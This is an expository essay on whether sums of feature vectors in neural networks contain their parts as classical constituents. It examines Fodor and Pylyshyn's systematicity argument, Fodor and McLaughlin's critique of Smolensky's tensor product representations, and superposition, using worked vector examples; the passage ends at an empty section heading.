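# Whether a sum of feature vectors contains its parts as classical constituents

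## Classical constituents and sums of feature vectors

Some representations have other representations as parts. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary", which appears with the same meaning in "Mary loves John". According to the classical theory in cognitive science, a person who thinks that John loves Mary has a physical structure in the brain that, like a sentence, has a symbol for Mary among its parts. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, the state of a group of units is a list of numbers. Many researchers hold that this list is a sum of vectors, each of which stands for one property or item. It is unclear whether a sum has parts at all. The number 7 is 3 + 4 and also 5 + 2, but we wouldn't normally say that it contains a 3. Vectors differ from plain numbers in ways that weaken the comparison, and philosophers have argued since about 1990 over whether a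 sum of vectors can contain the vectors that were added, as a sentence contains its words.

The argument depends on a distinction between two ways of counting symbols. Liebesman illustrates it in *Types and Tokens* with a note to a child: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if we count types, or kinds of word, and four if we count tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. The terms come from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one such word. To token a word is to produce an occurrence of it, for example by writing or speaking it. Mental states also have types and tokens: pain is a type of state, and the pain in someone's knee this morning is a token of it.

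A token need not be a piece of matter. If a mason chisels a word into a rock, the token seems to be the space the chisel left, not the rock. Liebesman, who takes this example from the philosopher David Kaplan, concludes that tokening a word is not always as straightforward as it is with ordinary inscriptions and utterances. The same caution applies to networks, since nobody writes anything down in them.

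The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin defined a classical constituent in 1990 as a part that one must token whenever one tokens the whole. "Mary" is a classical constituent of "John loves Mary" because nobody can write the sentence without writing "Mary". A spy who agrees to let "S17" mean that John loves Mary can express the same content without writing "Mary", so "Mary" is not a classical constituent of "S17".

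### What a classical architecture requires

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had set out the underlying demand two years earlier in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units, each of which sums its inputs and passes on some function of the total. On their account, connectionists and classical theorists both believe in internal representations but disagree about how those representations are related. Connectionists accept only causal relations as basic, in which one node excites or inhibits another. A node is whatever bears content in the network, whether a single unit or a pattern over many. Classical theorists also accept structural relations, chiefly the relation of a constituent to the whole it belongs to.

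Two claims define a classical model in their sense. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Representations are either atomic or molecular, and a molecular representation has constituents that are themselves atomic or molecular. Its content depends on the contents of those constituents and on how they are combined. The second claim is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a rule may derive P from any representation of the form P&Q. The rule applies to "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)" just as it does to "A&B", because it depends on the form of the expression and not on how complicated the two sides are.

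Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both claims as claims about physical things. The relation "part of" between a simple symbol and a complex one has to correspond to some physical relation among brain states. They illustrate this with a mapping F from expressions to physical states. For atomic symbols, one lists the values of F. For complex ones, a rule builds them up: F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]), where B is a physical relation that joins the state for P to the state for Q. Applying the rule twice gives the state for "(A&B)&C", so the same relation, or a functionally equivalent one, joins A to B and then joins A&B to C. The physical properties that encode the structure must also be the ones that make the system behave as it does, so a machine that held structured expressions but whose behavior had other causes would not qualify.

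Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from A&B. The first is a network in which exciting node 1, labeled "A&B", excites node 2, labeled "A". The second writes expressions on a tape, and whenever a token of the form P&Q appears there, it writes a token of P. The tokens of "A&B" on the tape "literally contain, as proper parts" tokens of "A", whereas node 1 has no part that means A. The label on node 1 does contain "A", but Fodor and Pylyshyn warn against confusing the label with the node, since erasing every label in the diagram would not change how the network runs.

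Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about features, in terms close to how networks are described today. Connectionists had proposed that a concept such as CUP is a pattern over many "microfeatures", including has-a-handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that calling has-a-handle a constituent of CUP mistakes a relation between meanings for a relation between symbols. Every bachelor is an unmarried man, but the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor". "Real constituency does have to do with parts and wholes", they write, and the symbol "Mary" is literally a part of the symbol "John loves Mary".

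They also don't think that a set of features can stand in for a sentence. Suppose the belief that John loves Mary is the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. The subset {John-subject, Mary-object} corresponds to no constituent of the sentence. The problem is worse for longer beliefs. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the set doesn't specify whether Mary is the object of the loving or of the hating. A separate primitive feature for every such combination could distinguish them, but this would require roughly as many primitives as a language has sentences.

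A constituent can be "literally a part" of a complex symbol without being spatially inside it. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the token of an atomic symbol need not take up a smaller region of space than the token of a complex symbol, even one that contains it. In an ordinary computer, symbols that are adjacent as far as the program is concerned may be scattered across the memory. A constituent can therefore be spread over many units. But a representation that is spread over many units doesn't necessarily have constituents, because constituents must have meanings of their own, and a single unit in a distributed pattern may mean nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn do require some physical relation between part and whole that plays a causal role. They don't specify which relation, so a defender of vector sums can try to propose one that holds between a sum and its parts.

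### Systematicity and the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn want constituents in order to explain what they call systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas a tourist who has memorised lines from a phrase book may know only one of the two. They argue that thought follows the same pattern, even in animals that don't speak. An animal that violated it could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They admit that this is an empirical matter and bet that such animals are not the norm.

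Constituents explain the pattern. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a transitive verb and a noun phrase in that order, then anyone who can build one of the sentences can also build the other. The explanation also depends on each word making about the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. The parallel conclusion for thought is that the two mental representations "must be made of the same parts". If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, the ability to think one would be no more connected to the ability to think the other than knowing the word "rabbit" is to knowing the word "tree".

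Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from productivity, the capacity to understand indefinitely many sentences. They put less weight on this argument because it assumes that human competence has no upper bound, an idealisation that connectionists reject. The argument from systematicity doesn't need this assumption. But it infers shared parts as the best explanation of systematicity, which they acknowledge when they remark that no other explanation seems to be available. A plausible rival explanation would therefore weaken the argument.

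Later writers usually present the upshot as a dilemma. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, put it this way: either a network lacks combinatorial structure and fails to explain systematicity, or it displays systematicity because it implements a classical symbol system, and so describes the machinery on which a classical mind runs without offering an alternative theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept networks as implementations. A Turing machine built from connectionist units is still classical at the level that interests a psychologist. They also list options that the dilemma leaves out. One is to keep structured representations while explaining thought by association, which they regard as hopeless. Another is to limit networks to the kinds of cognition that consist of statistical inference, which they regard as a modest role.

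Russin and colleagues report two objections that limit what the dilemma can prove. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the argument against networks appeals to basic features that every network has, including networks that implement a classical system. Without an exemption for those networks, the argument would show that they are unsystematic too, which all parties deny. Robert Hadley observed in 1997 that a classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either, because one could program a symbol system to handle "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John". These objections weaken the claim that networks as such cannot be systematic and that classical systems must be. A connectionist must still explain what makes a particular network systematic, and that requires looking at its representations. If those representations have classical constituents, and the network's processes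 respond to them, the network implements a classical system. If they have none, its systematicity needs a different explanation. Russin and colleagues note that ordinary distributed representations have no natural notion of parts, and vector sums are the obvious place to look for one.

### Activity vectors and feature directions

An activity vector lists the activation values of a group of units at one moment, in a fixed order. With two units it is a point in a plane, and with d units it is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. The vectors inside a language model commonly have thousands of entries.

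A feature direction is a fixed vector in this space that stands for one property or item. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the well-known example of word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks in general represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term in machine learning. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each direction as having a slider, with a new input setting many sliders at once.

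A network can represent several features at once by adding their vectors. If feature 1 has direction w₁ and strength x₁, and feature 2 has direction w₂ and strength x₂, the activity vector is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. A red square might give the vector for red plus the vector for square. The hypothesis in this form does not specify how a network would mark which item does what to which. For that reason, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the success of feature vectors incomplete.

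It is hard to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would admit mixtures such as cat-plus-car alongside cat and car. The second, any property that humans find intelligible, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein shapes may have learned a chemical property that nobody yet understands. They use the third, which they concede is slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a part to have content before it can be a constituent, so uncertainty about what counts as a feature also makes it uncertain what counts as a constituent.

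Most features are absent from most inputs. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, build this into their model. They assume a dictionary of n feature directions w₁, …, wₙ such that every activity vector h that can occur is close to a sum with at most k terms:

h ≈ Σ xⱼwⱼ, with j ranging over a set K of at most k features and every xⱼ ≥ 0.

When k is small compared with n, the sum is sparse. A trained network's dictionary is not known in advance, so researchers search for it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite activity vectors as sparse sums.

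Linear readout recovers the strength of a feature from the activity vector. It takes the dot product of the activity vector with a fixed list of weights, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A unit in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of this kind, so it can respond to a linearly encoded feature in a single step. Elhage and colleagues call such features "linearly accessible". But linear accessibility is a separate condition from linear encoding. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear encoding as a restriction on how features make up the activations and linear accessibility as a restriction on the probe that recovers them, and shows that the first does not imply the second.

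### Two units, two patterns

Let a network have two units, and let the pattern a = (1, 1) stand for red and the pattern b = (1, −1) for square. When both features are present at strength 1, the activity vector is

a + b = (1 + 1, 1 − 1) = (2, 0).

Neither pattern is visible in the sum, (2, 0). The first unit's value, 2, appears in neither a nor b, and the second unit is 0 although it is nonzero in both. Yet the dot product of (2, 0) with a is 2×1 + 0×1 = 2, and with b it is 2×1 + 0×(−1) = 2. Dividing each by 2, the dot product of either pattern with itself, gives 1 and 1, the strengths at which a and b were added. The same procedure recovers strengths of 3 and 1 from (4, 2), which is the sum of three parts a and one part b. It works because a and b are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product, 1×1 + 1×(−1), is 0, so no amount of b changes the readout for a.

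Now let red be a = (1, 0) and square be b = (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and each part appears on its own unit, so the first unit could be identified as the token of "red". If any vector sum has constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, this one looks like the best candidate, although it is also the case where addition mixes the parts least, since no unit is nonzero in both vectors.

One linear transformation carries every vector of the second code to the corresponding vector of the first, and its inverse is the readout above, two dot products each divided by 2. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one applies such a transformation to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model computes the same thing as before, with entirely different activity on the individual units. Where this holds, they say that the space has no privileged basis, and a single unit is no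 more significant than any other direction. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats a mere rotation of a unit-by-unit code as distributed only in a trivial sense. Someone who says that (1, 1) contains the constituent "red" and (2, 0) does not must explain why the answer should depend on a difference that has no effect on what the system computes.

The equivalence does not hold in the many layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This function is commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU leaves (0, 1) unchanged but turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the network's choice of code affects the layer's output.

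Successful readout does not by itself show that a part is present. In another of Olah's examples, a network has one unit for each combination of colour and shape: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. Adding the activities of the first two units gives a perfect linear readout for red, but Olah doubts that this code has a feature for red. The case resembles node 1 in Fodor and Pylyshyn's network, where "A&B" is a complex label on a simple state. In a code with one unit for red and another for square, by contrast, the two features combine to represent a red square. Both codes let a later unit detect red, so the difference between them must be something other than whether red can be read out.

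### Two meanings of superposition

Writers on networks use "superposition" in two senses, and the difference affects how well readout works. In the plain sense, it means adding vectors so that one activity vector represents several items. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and call purple, (1, 1), a superposition of the two. The two-unit codes for red and square are also superpositions in this sense, and their readouts are exact.

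Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only for a representation with more feature directions than units, which is more clearly called overcomplete superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example by adding a third colour to the plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), so that the three arrows are at equal angles. Three directions in a plane cannot all be orthogonal, so each colour causes errors, called interference, in the readout of the others. Red plus green at full strength gives about (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with red and green are each 0.5 instead of 1, and its dot product with blue, which is absent, is −1 instead of 0.

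Interference can also push a readout up. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in the plane. When two neighbours are active, the readout for either is 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is the cosine of the 72-degree angle between them. The three inactive features then have negative readouts, which a ReLU would set to zero. But when non-neighbours such as features 1 and 3 are active, the readout is 0.62 for feature 2, the inactive feature between them, and only 0.19 for each active feature.

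Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, despite the interference this causes, if the features are rare enough. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were often active together, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more extra features, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Olah describes a trade-off between overcomplete superposition and what he calls composition, in which independent features are active together to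 represent one object. The more freely features combine, the fewer of them a given number of units can hold.

A sum in a large network is therefore likely to resemble (2, 0) more than (1, 1), and its readouts are also approximate. Each summand has its own meaning, makes a definite contribution to the total, and can often be recovered by an operation that the next layer performs anyway. But no unit or set of units need display the pattern for any one feature, and the state of the network is a single list of values in which the contributions have already merged. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a constituent to be physically present and to have effects, though not to occupy a place of its own. It remains a question whether a network whose two units stand at 2 and 0 contains tokens of (1, 1) and (1, −1), or is only in a state from which someone could work out that they had been added.

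## The 1990 argument that vectors do not contain their constituents

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a network whose state is a sum of vectors contains no tokens of those vectors. They were replying to Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, who had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn in two papers of 1987 and 1988. Their paper, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (reprinted in 1991), describes Smolensky as trying to avoid both horns of the dilemma with a kind of distributed representation that would have enough internal structure to explain systematicity, but whose parts would not be classical symbols. Smolensky offered an informal example about a cup of coffee and then a general mathematical scheme, the tensor product representation.

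### The cup of coffee

In the coffee example, a network represents a cup with coffee by switching on one unit for each of six microfeatures: upright container, curved porcelain surface, finger-sized handle, hot liquid, burnt odour, and brown liquid touching porcelain. For an empty cup, only the first three are on. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves hot liquid, burnt odour, and brown liquid touching porcelain. Smolensky proposed treating this remainder as the network's representation of coffee, and therefore as a constituent of its representation of a cup with coffee.

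This example seems to favour containment, because the three units in the remainder are also on in the full pattern and could be identified as a token of the remainder. But the remainder does not represent coffee in general. One of its features, brown liquid touching porcelain, is present only when the coffee is in a china cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would have left features of dry grounds in a metal cylinder. Smolensky accepted this, describing the remainder as a representation of coffee in the context of a cup, and he regarded such dependence on context as normal for connectionist constituents.

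The dependence on context is a problem if the constituents are supposed to explain systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation needs a symbol that makes about the same contribution wherever it occurs. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, points out that we never find people who can form the idea of a cup of black coffee but not the idea of a black cup of coffee. We would expect this if both ideas contained the same symbol for "black". But if black liquid and black porcelain are separate microfeatures, a network could have a unit for one and none for the other. The coffee example is also open to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about has-a-handle. A burnt odour has something to do with what coffee is, but it doesn't follow that a symbol for the odour is part of a symbol for coffee. Lormand, however, argues that the representations in the example do have syntactic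 parts.

### Fillers multiplied by roles

The tensor product representation avoids the problem of context dependence by giving each item one fixed vector and marking its position with another. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The scheme addresses binding, which is how a network marks which item fills which position. Simple addition cannot do this, because the vectors for John, loves and Mary have the same sum in any order.

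Most earlier networks gave each position its own group of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time using seven pools of units, each with a unit for every letter. Smolensky compares the pools to registers, the fixed storage slots of an ordinary computer, and thinks them unnatural in a network. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a shorter account from 1988, gives two reasons. First, pools fill up abruptly, so a network with seven of them holds seven letters easily but has no room for an eighth. Second, similar items have similar representations only when they occupy the same position. Smolensky wanted a code in which every unit could help represent every constituent.

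To build one, the modeller first analyses each structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. A sentence might have the roles of subject, verb and object. The modeller then chooses an activity vector for each filler and another for each role. To bind a filler to a role, one takes their tensor product, written f ⊗ r, which is the list of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. A filler vector with n entries and a role vector with m entries give n × m products, and the network has one binding unit for each. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

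s = Σ f ⊗ r, with one term for each filler f and the role r that it occupies in the structure.

For "John loves Mary", let the fillers have two entries and the roles three:

John = (2, 1), loves = (1, 1), Mary = (1, 3)

subject = (1, 1, 0), verb = (0, 0, 1), object = (1, −1, 0)

The network then needs six binding units. Units 1 to 3 hold the filler's first entry multiplied by each of the role's entries, and units 4 to 6 hold the filler's second entry multiplied by each of them.

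| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| loves ⊗ verb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary ⊗ object | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Only the last row is present on the units. To find the subject, one takes the dot product of each half of that row with the subject vector, (1, 1, 0). The first half gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the second gives 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. Dividing both by 2, the dot product of the subject vector with itself, gives (2, 1), which is John. The same procedure with the object vector gives (1, 3), which is Mary. This step, called unbinding, is a linear readout of the kind described earlier, with the role vector supplying the weights. "Mary loves John" is encoded as (3, −1, 1, 4, 2, 1), so the two sentences have different codes, and unbinding the subject now gives Mary.

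Recovery is exact here because the three role vectors are orthogonal, but Smolensky shows that they only need to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding then uses a different vector from binding. If subject were (1, 0) and object (1, 1), for example, one could unbind the subject with (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Each role must also have only one filler. If John and Mary were both subjects, unbinding would return their sum, (3, 4), and one could not tell from it which two people had been added. As the number of roles in use approaches the number of role units, the role vectors become harder to keep distinct and recovery gradually gets worse. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation and counts it as an advantage over pools.

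The scheme extends to structures inside structures, because a role can itself be a tensor product. Smolensky's example is the vowel in "week". Its role is to stand between a [w] and a [k], so the scheme multiplies the vowel's vector by the product of the vectors for the two consonants. The number of units grows rapidly, since three vectors with 10 entries each give 1,000 products.

A network can carry out the binding itself if it has real filler units and role units as well as binding units. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) describes such a network, which Smolensky designed. Junctions between the groups multiply the incoming activities and add each product to the binding units' current activities, so the network builds up the sentence one binding at a time. Once the sentence is in place, putting the subject vector on the role units produces John's vector on the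 filler units. The network can also take John's vector as input and produce the vector for his role, but with the vectors above the result would not be exact, because three filler vectors with two entries each cannot be linearly independent.

But Smolensky did not require the extra units. In his 1988 diagrams, the filler and role units along the edges are "imagined", and only the binding units represent anything. He also treats the operations that assemble a complex vector from simpler ones as mathematical descriptions, and the person analysing the network may be the only one who performs them. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection concerns the status of these imagined items.

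### The argument in steps

In a passage that Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin present their definition of a classical constituent as a stipulation. With that in place, one can set out their case against Smolensky as follows:

1. One expression is a classical constituent of another only if a token of the first occurs whenever a token of the second does.
2. When a summed vector occurs in a network, the vectors that went into the sum do not occur, except by accident.
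3. So those vectors are not classical constituents of the sum.
4. What does not occur cannot cause anything.
5. So no process in the network can respond to those vectors as parts of the sum.
6. Only processes that respond to the constituents of mental representations can explain systematicity.
7. So Smolensky's summed vectors do not explain systematicity.

The example illustrates the claim that the added vectors do not occur in the sum. John's binding is (2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0), but the units have the values (3, 1, 1, 4, −2, 1). John's own vector, (2, 1), doesn't appear there either. Guarini, who defends Smolensky, accepts this premise. He contrasts the written sentence "Jack loves Jill", where one can find the word "Jack", with a vector in which the pattern for Jack will appear only by chance.

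In the vector for "Mary loves John", the last two units have the values 2 and 1, which match John's vector by chance. The 2 is a contribution of 3 from Mary minus 1 from John, and the 1 comes from the verb. The match has nothing to do with John's being in the sentence, and other role vectors would have removed it. The definition says "whenever" because a theory that explains related abilities by shared parts cannot use a part that occurs in some tokens of the whole but not in others.

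The verb is an exception of a different kind. Units 3 and 6 have the values (1, 1), the vector for loves, in every sentence whose verb is "loves". The verb has these two binding units to itself because its role vector is zero except in one entry, where the other two role vectors are zero. The two units are in effect a pool like those in NETtalk, and Smolensky treats pools as a special case of his scheme. The premise is therefore true of tensor products whose role vectors overlap, and false of some others. A classicist can concede this, because if every role had its own pool, each filler would be present on its own units whenever the whole was present, and the network would look like an implementation of a classical system. Smolensky thought overlapping roles were distinctive of his proposal, and the objection applies to it because of them.

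Fodor and McLaughlin's causal claim is easiest to see by considering what a unit in the next layer receives. Tetzlaff's dissertation *Bee-ing There* (2006), which defends the classical side, describes connectionist processing as sensitive to the activity levels of individual nodes. A unit that takes input from unit 1 receives that unit's activity, 3, multiplied by some weight. John contributed 2 of the 3 and Mary 1, but the effect would be the same if they had contributed 5 and −2. The classical machine, by contrast, infers A from A&B by finding a token of "A" on its tape and copying it. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that if nothing in the network corresponds to that token, nothing in the network can do what the token does. "Classical constituents can't be just imaginary", they write, discussing Smolensky's own description of his filler and role units.

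### What the argument stipulates

The definition of a classical constituent is a stipulation, so no fact about networks could refute it. For the same reason, the conclusion that summed vectors have no classical constituents shows little on its own. Guarini uses "constituent" in much the same way, for parts that occur whenever the whole does, but he argues that what he calls the "components" of vectors are enough to explain systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin need the further claim that only classical constituents can explain it.

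The stipulation is also weaker than a full definition, because "only if" gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. The string "hn lov" occurs whenever someone writes "John loves Mary", and nobody considers it a constituent. Something more, presumably a meaning and a place in the grammar, distinguishes constituents from other fragments. So a defender of vectors who showed that some pattern is always present on the units would remove one objection to calling it a constituent, but would not yet have shown that it is one.

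Aydede finds little support for the causal claim that structure-sensitive processing requires tokens of the parts. He thinks this claim is the real basis of the criticism, since Fodor and McLaughlin want tokens to be present so that processes can be sensitive to structure. Because the claim is not a logical truth, he reads it as one about what the laws of nature allow. One would expect evidence for such a claim, but Aydede finds only a rhetorical appeal to the lack of any other way for this processing to happen, as though the point were obvious. Writing in 1997, he reached a "Scotch verdict" of not proven. Fodor and McLaughlin might turn out to be right, but nobody yet knew that they were.

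The premise that what does not occur cannot cause anything is hard to dispute, but it is doubtful that this means no process can respond to the vectors in the sum. Unbinding with the subject vector applies the same weights to every sentence, and returns (2, 1) when John is the subject and (1, 3) when Mary is. The result therefore depends on which filler went into the subject role. Fodor and McLaughlin would say that it depends only on six activity values. Both descriptions are correct, and the argument needs a reason to think that the second excludes the first. Experiments on trained networks are relevant to whether it does.

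Fodor and McLaughlin also accuse Smolensky of failing to distinguish having constituent structure from representing it. A catalogue entry that reads "altarpiece, three panels" represents an object with three panels, but the entry has no panels. Similarly, they hold that someone who knows the scheme can work out a sentence's subject, verb and object from a tensor product vector, but the vector itself doesn't have the sentence's constituent structure.

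The distinction is sound and identifies a real risk in arguing from decodability. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar point about labels on nodes. But it adds less to the case against Smolensky than it seems to, because Aydede reports that Fodor and McLaughlin base the charge on the vectors not literally containing their constituents, a conclusion they have already drawn from the stipulation. He also finds them ambivalent, since elsewhere in the paper they seem willing to grant that tensor products have constituent structure "in an extended sense". If they do grant this, the disagreement is about whether structure in the extended sense can guide a process, which depends on whether the causal claim is true.

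### Permitting systematicity and guaranteeing it

Fodor and McLaughlin have a further objection that does not depend on what the units contain. They allow that Smolensky could wire a network so that it has a vector for aRb, such as "John loves Mary", if and only if it has one for bRa, "Mary loves John". But he could also wire it so that the vector for aRb comes with one for an unrelated thought, zSq, or one for *The Last of the Mohicans*. Nothing in the architecture favours the first arrangement. A mind with this architecture might be systematic, but only by an accident of its wiring, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin hold that systematicity is a law of nature.

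They say that a classical architecture leaves no such choice. The representations of a, R and b are constituents of the representation of aRb, and tokening a representation requires tokening its constituents. Anyone who meets the conditions for representing aRb therefore also meets those for representing bRa. They conclude that "the Classical picture explains systematicity and the Connectionist picture doesn't".

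Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, examines this passage at length and calls its appeal to natural law untenable. He disputes two of its claims. One is that, by a law of nature, nobody can think aRb without being able to think bRa. Hadley points to substantial evidence that children in the early stages of learning a language are not strongly systematic, and says that those who think language is a precondition of thought will also contest the law. He also limits the claim to what people can think or understand, rather than believe. Someone can believe that Kim sees a tree, but it is far from clear that the same person could believe that a tree sees Kim, though anyone can at least imagine a cartoon of the tree looking at Kim.

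Some philosophers object that systematicity needs no explanation because it follows from how we ascribe thoughts. As Lormand describes their view, we don't credit someone with the thought that John loves Mary unless that person can also think that Mary loves John, so an unsystematic mind would be a contradiction in terms. Lormand replies that this still leaves something to explain. He defines a "pseudothought" as a state just like a thought, except that the related states are missing. A definition cannot explain why people regularly have thoughts and never merely have pseudothoughts. McLaughlin returned to the dispute in *Systematicity redux* (2009), which leaves aside the attempts to meet the challenge and defends the challenge itself by spelling out a notion of systematicity that clearly applies to thought.

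The other claim Hadley disputes, that systematicity is built into the classical picture, is more important to the comparison with networks. He agrees that a classical system cannot token aRb without tokening a, R and b, but he asks how this ensures that the system can think bRa. A system could have the three pieces without being able to put them together in another order. To do that, it needs rules or algorithms that assemble and process symbols according to their form, and Fodor and McLaughlin say little about what these are.

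Smolensky had drawn a harsher conclusion in a 1994 passage that Hadley quotes, saying that the classical theory merely assumes systematicity as part of the definition of a symbol system and does not derive it from anything more basic. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because programs that parse and generate sentences contain algorithms of the right general kind, and a theorist may reasonably leave the details open. But he argues that any necessity in a classical system's systematicity depends on having such algorithms in place. A connectionist should then be allowed to assume equally general machinery, which in a network consists of weighted links, activation functions and firing thresholds. At least some networks with that machinery are systematic in the same sense as classical systems, and neither kind of system is systematic without its machinery. Either sort of machinery might have evolved,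 so neither is more arbitrary than the other. Hadley adds that by 1996 several groups had built networks with general wiring of this sort, so it was no longer only a theoretical possibility.

Guarini reaches a similar result by asking what "connectionist architecture" means. If the term covers every non-classical system made of many simple units working in parallel, then being connectionist doesn't guarantee systematicity, but a particular architecture in that class still might. The tensor product architecture does. A network that can build "John loves Mary" by Smolensky's method has the three filler vectors and the three role vectors, and can multiply and add them. It can use the same vectors and operations to build "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". One would have to add something to the network to prevent any of them.

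This seems to me the right reply to the objection as Fodor and McLaughlin put it.

They compare one particular kind of classical system, whose rules combine any noun phrase with any verb, with networks in general. A fair comparison would be between that system and a tensor product network, or between symbol systems in general and networks in general. Symbol systems in general include those programmed to handle only half of the sentences.

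This does not answer one of Fodor and McLaughlin's reservations. They doubt whether Smolensky can guarantee the pairing of aRb with bRa for arbitrary a, R and b "without making the imaginary units explicit". In the network that Guarini describes, the units are explicit. John's vector occurs on the filler units while the network builds the sentence, and again when someone queries it. The guarantee therefore comes from a device that tokens each filler separately, outside the sum. A network with only the six binding units would need another way to guarantee the pairing.

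Lormand thinks evolution could directly explain systematicity in a very simple creature, but not in people. He considers an insect-like creature with just four thoughts: that warm food is near, that cold water is near, and the two other combinations. Natural selection could have given it a separate node for each thought, and the set would be systematic without any shared parts. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from one person to the next and are not all innate. Evolution could explain human systematicity only indirectly, by explaining why people have an architecture that produces it. That architecture could be classical or something like Smolensky's.

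Hadley also challenges the claim that the constituents of a summed vector have no effects. He says Fodor and McLaughlin overlook how atomic constituents causally determine the mathematical properties of the complex vector, which can in turn produce systematic behaviour in a suitable network. In the example, replacing John's vector with another would change units 1, 2, 4 and 5, and so change what happens next. But John's vector has this effect before the sum is complete, whereas a classical constituent is still there afterwards for later processes to use. Hadley's point therefore shows that the components have effects, but not that the sum contains them.

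### Fodor's sequel

Fodor (1997) attacked the later version of Smolensky's account in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. As Fodor describes it, mental representations are vectors of unit activities that encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how a sentence divides into phrases and words. On this account, the structure of the trees explains "acausally" why thoughts are compositional. Fodor compares this explanation to the offer of a free lunch and concludes that it has no substance.

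Fodor's complaint continues the one from 1990. In a classical mind, the tree of constituents is physically present and its parts have effects. In Smolensky's network, only the vector is present, and its activity values determine what the network does next. Fodor objects that Smolensky still wants to use the tree to explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, without accepting that the classical constituents are there.

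Not every good explanation cites a cause. Eleven players cannot form two equal teams because eleven is odd, and that is a fact about the players even though it doesn't cause anything. The tree could explain something in a comparable way only if it were a fact about the network that its state encodes this tree and no other. Many different sets of vectors add up to (3, 1, 1, 4, −2, 1), so the network's wiring, or the way it uses the vector, would have to determine which set is the right one. Smolensky's defenders can argue that it does, so Fodor's dismissal is too quick if it rests only on the word "acausally".

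Tetzlaff considers the same proposal and judges that the acausal explanation is adequate but explains something other than systematicity. He holds that connectionism fails to explain systematicity because its constituents are not concatenative, and he applies this conclusion well beyond human thought. He argues that honeybees acquire navigational information in systematic ways. If only concatenative constituents can explain this, then the bees' mental representations must have them too, and such sophisticated navigators have something like a language of thought.

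## The view that structure does not need contained parts

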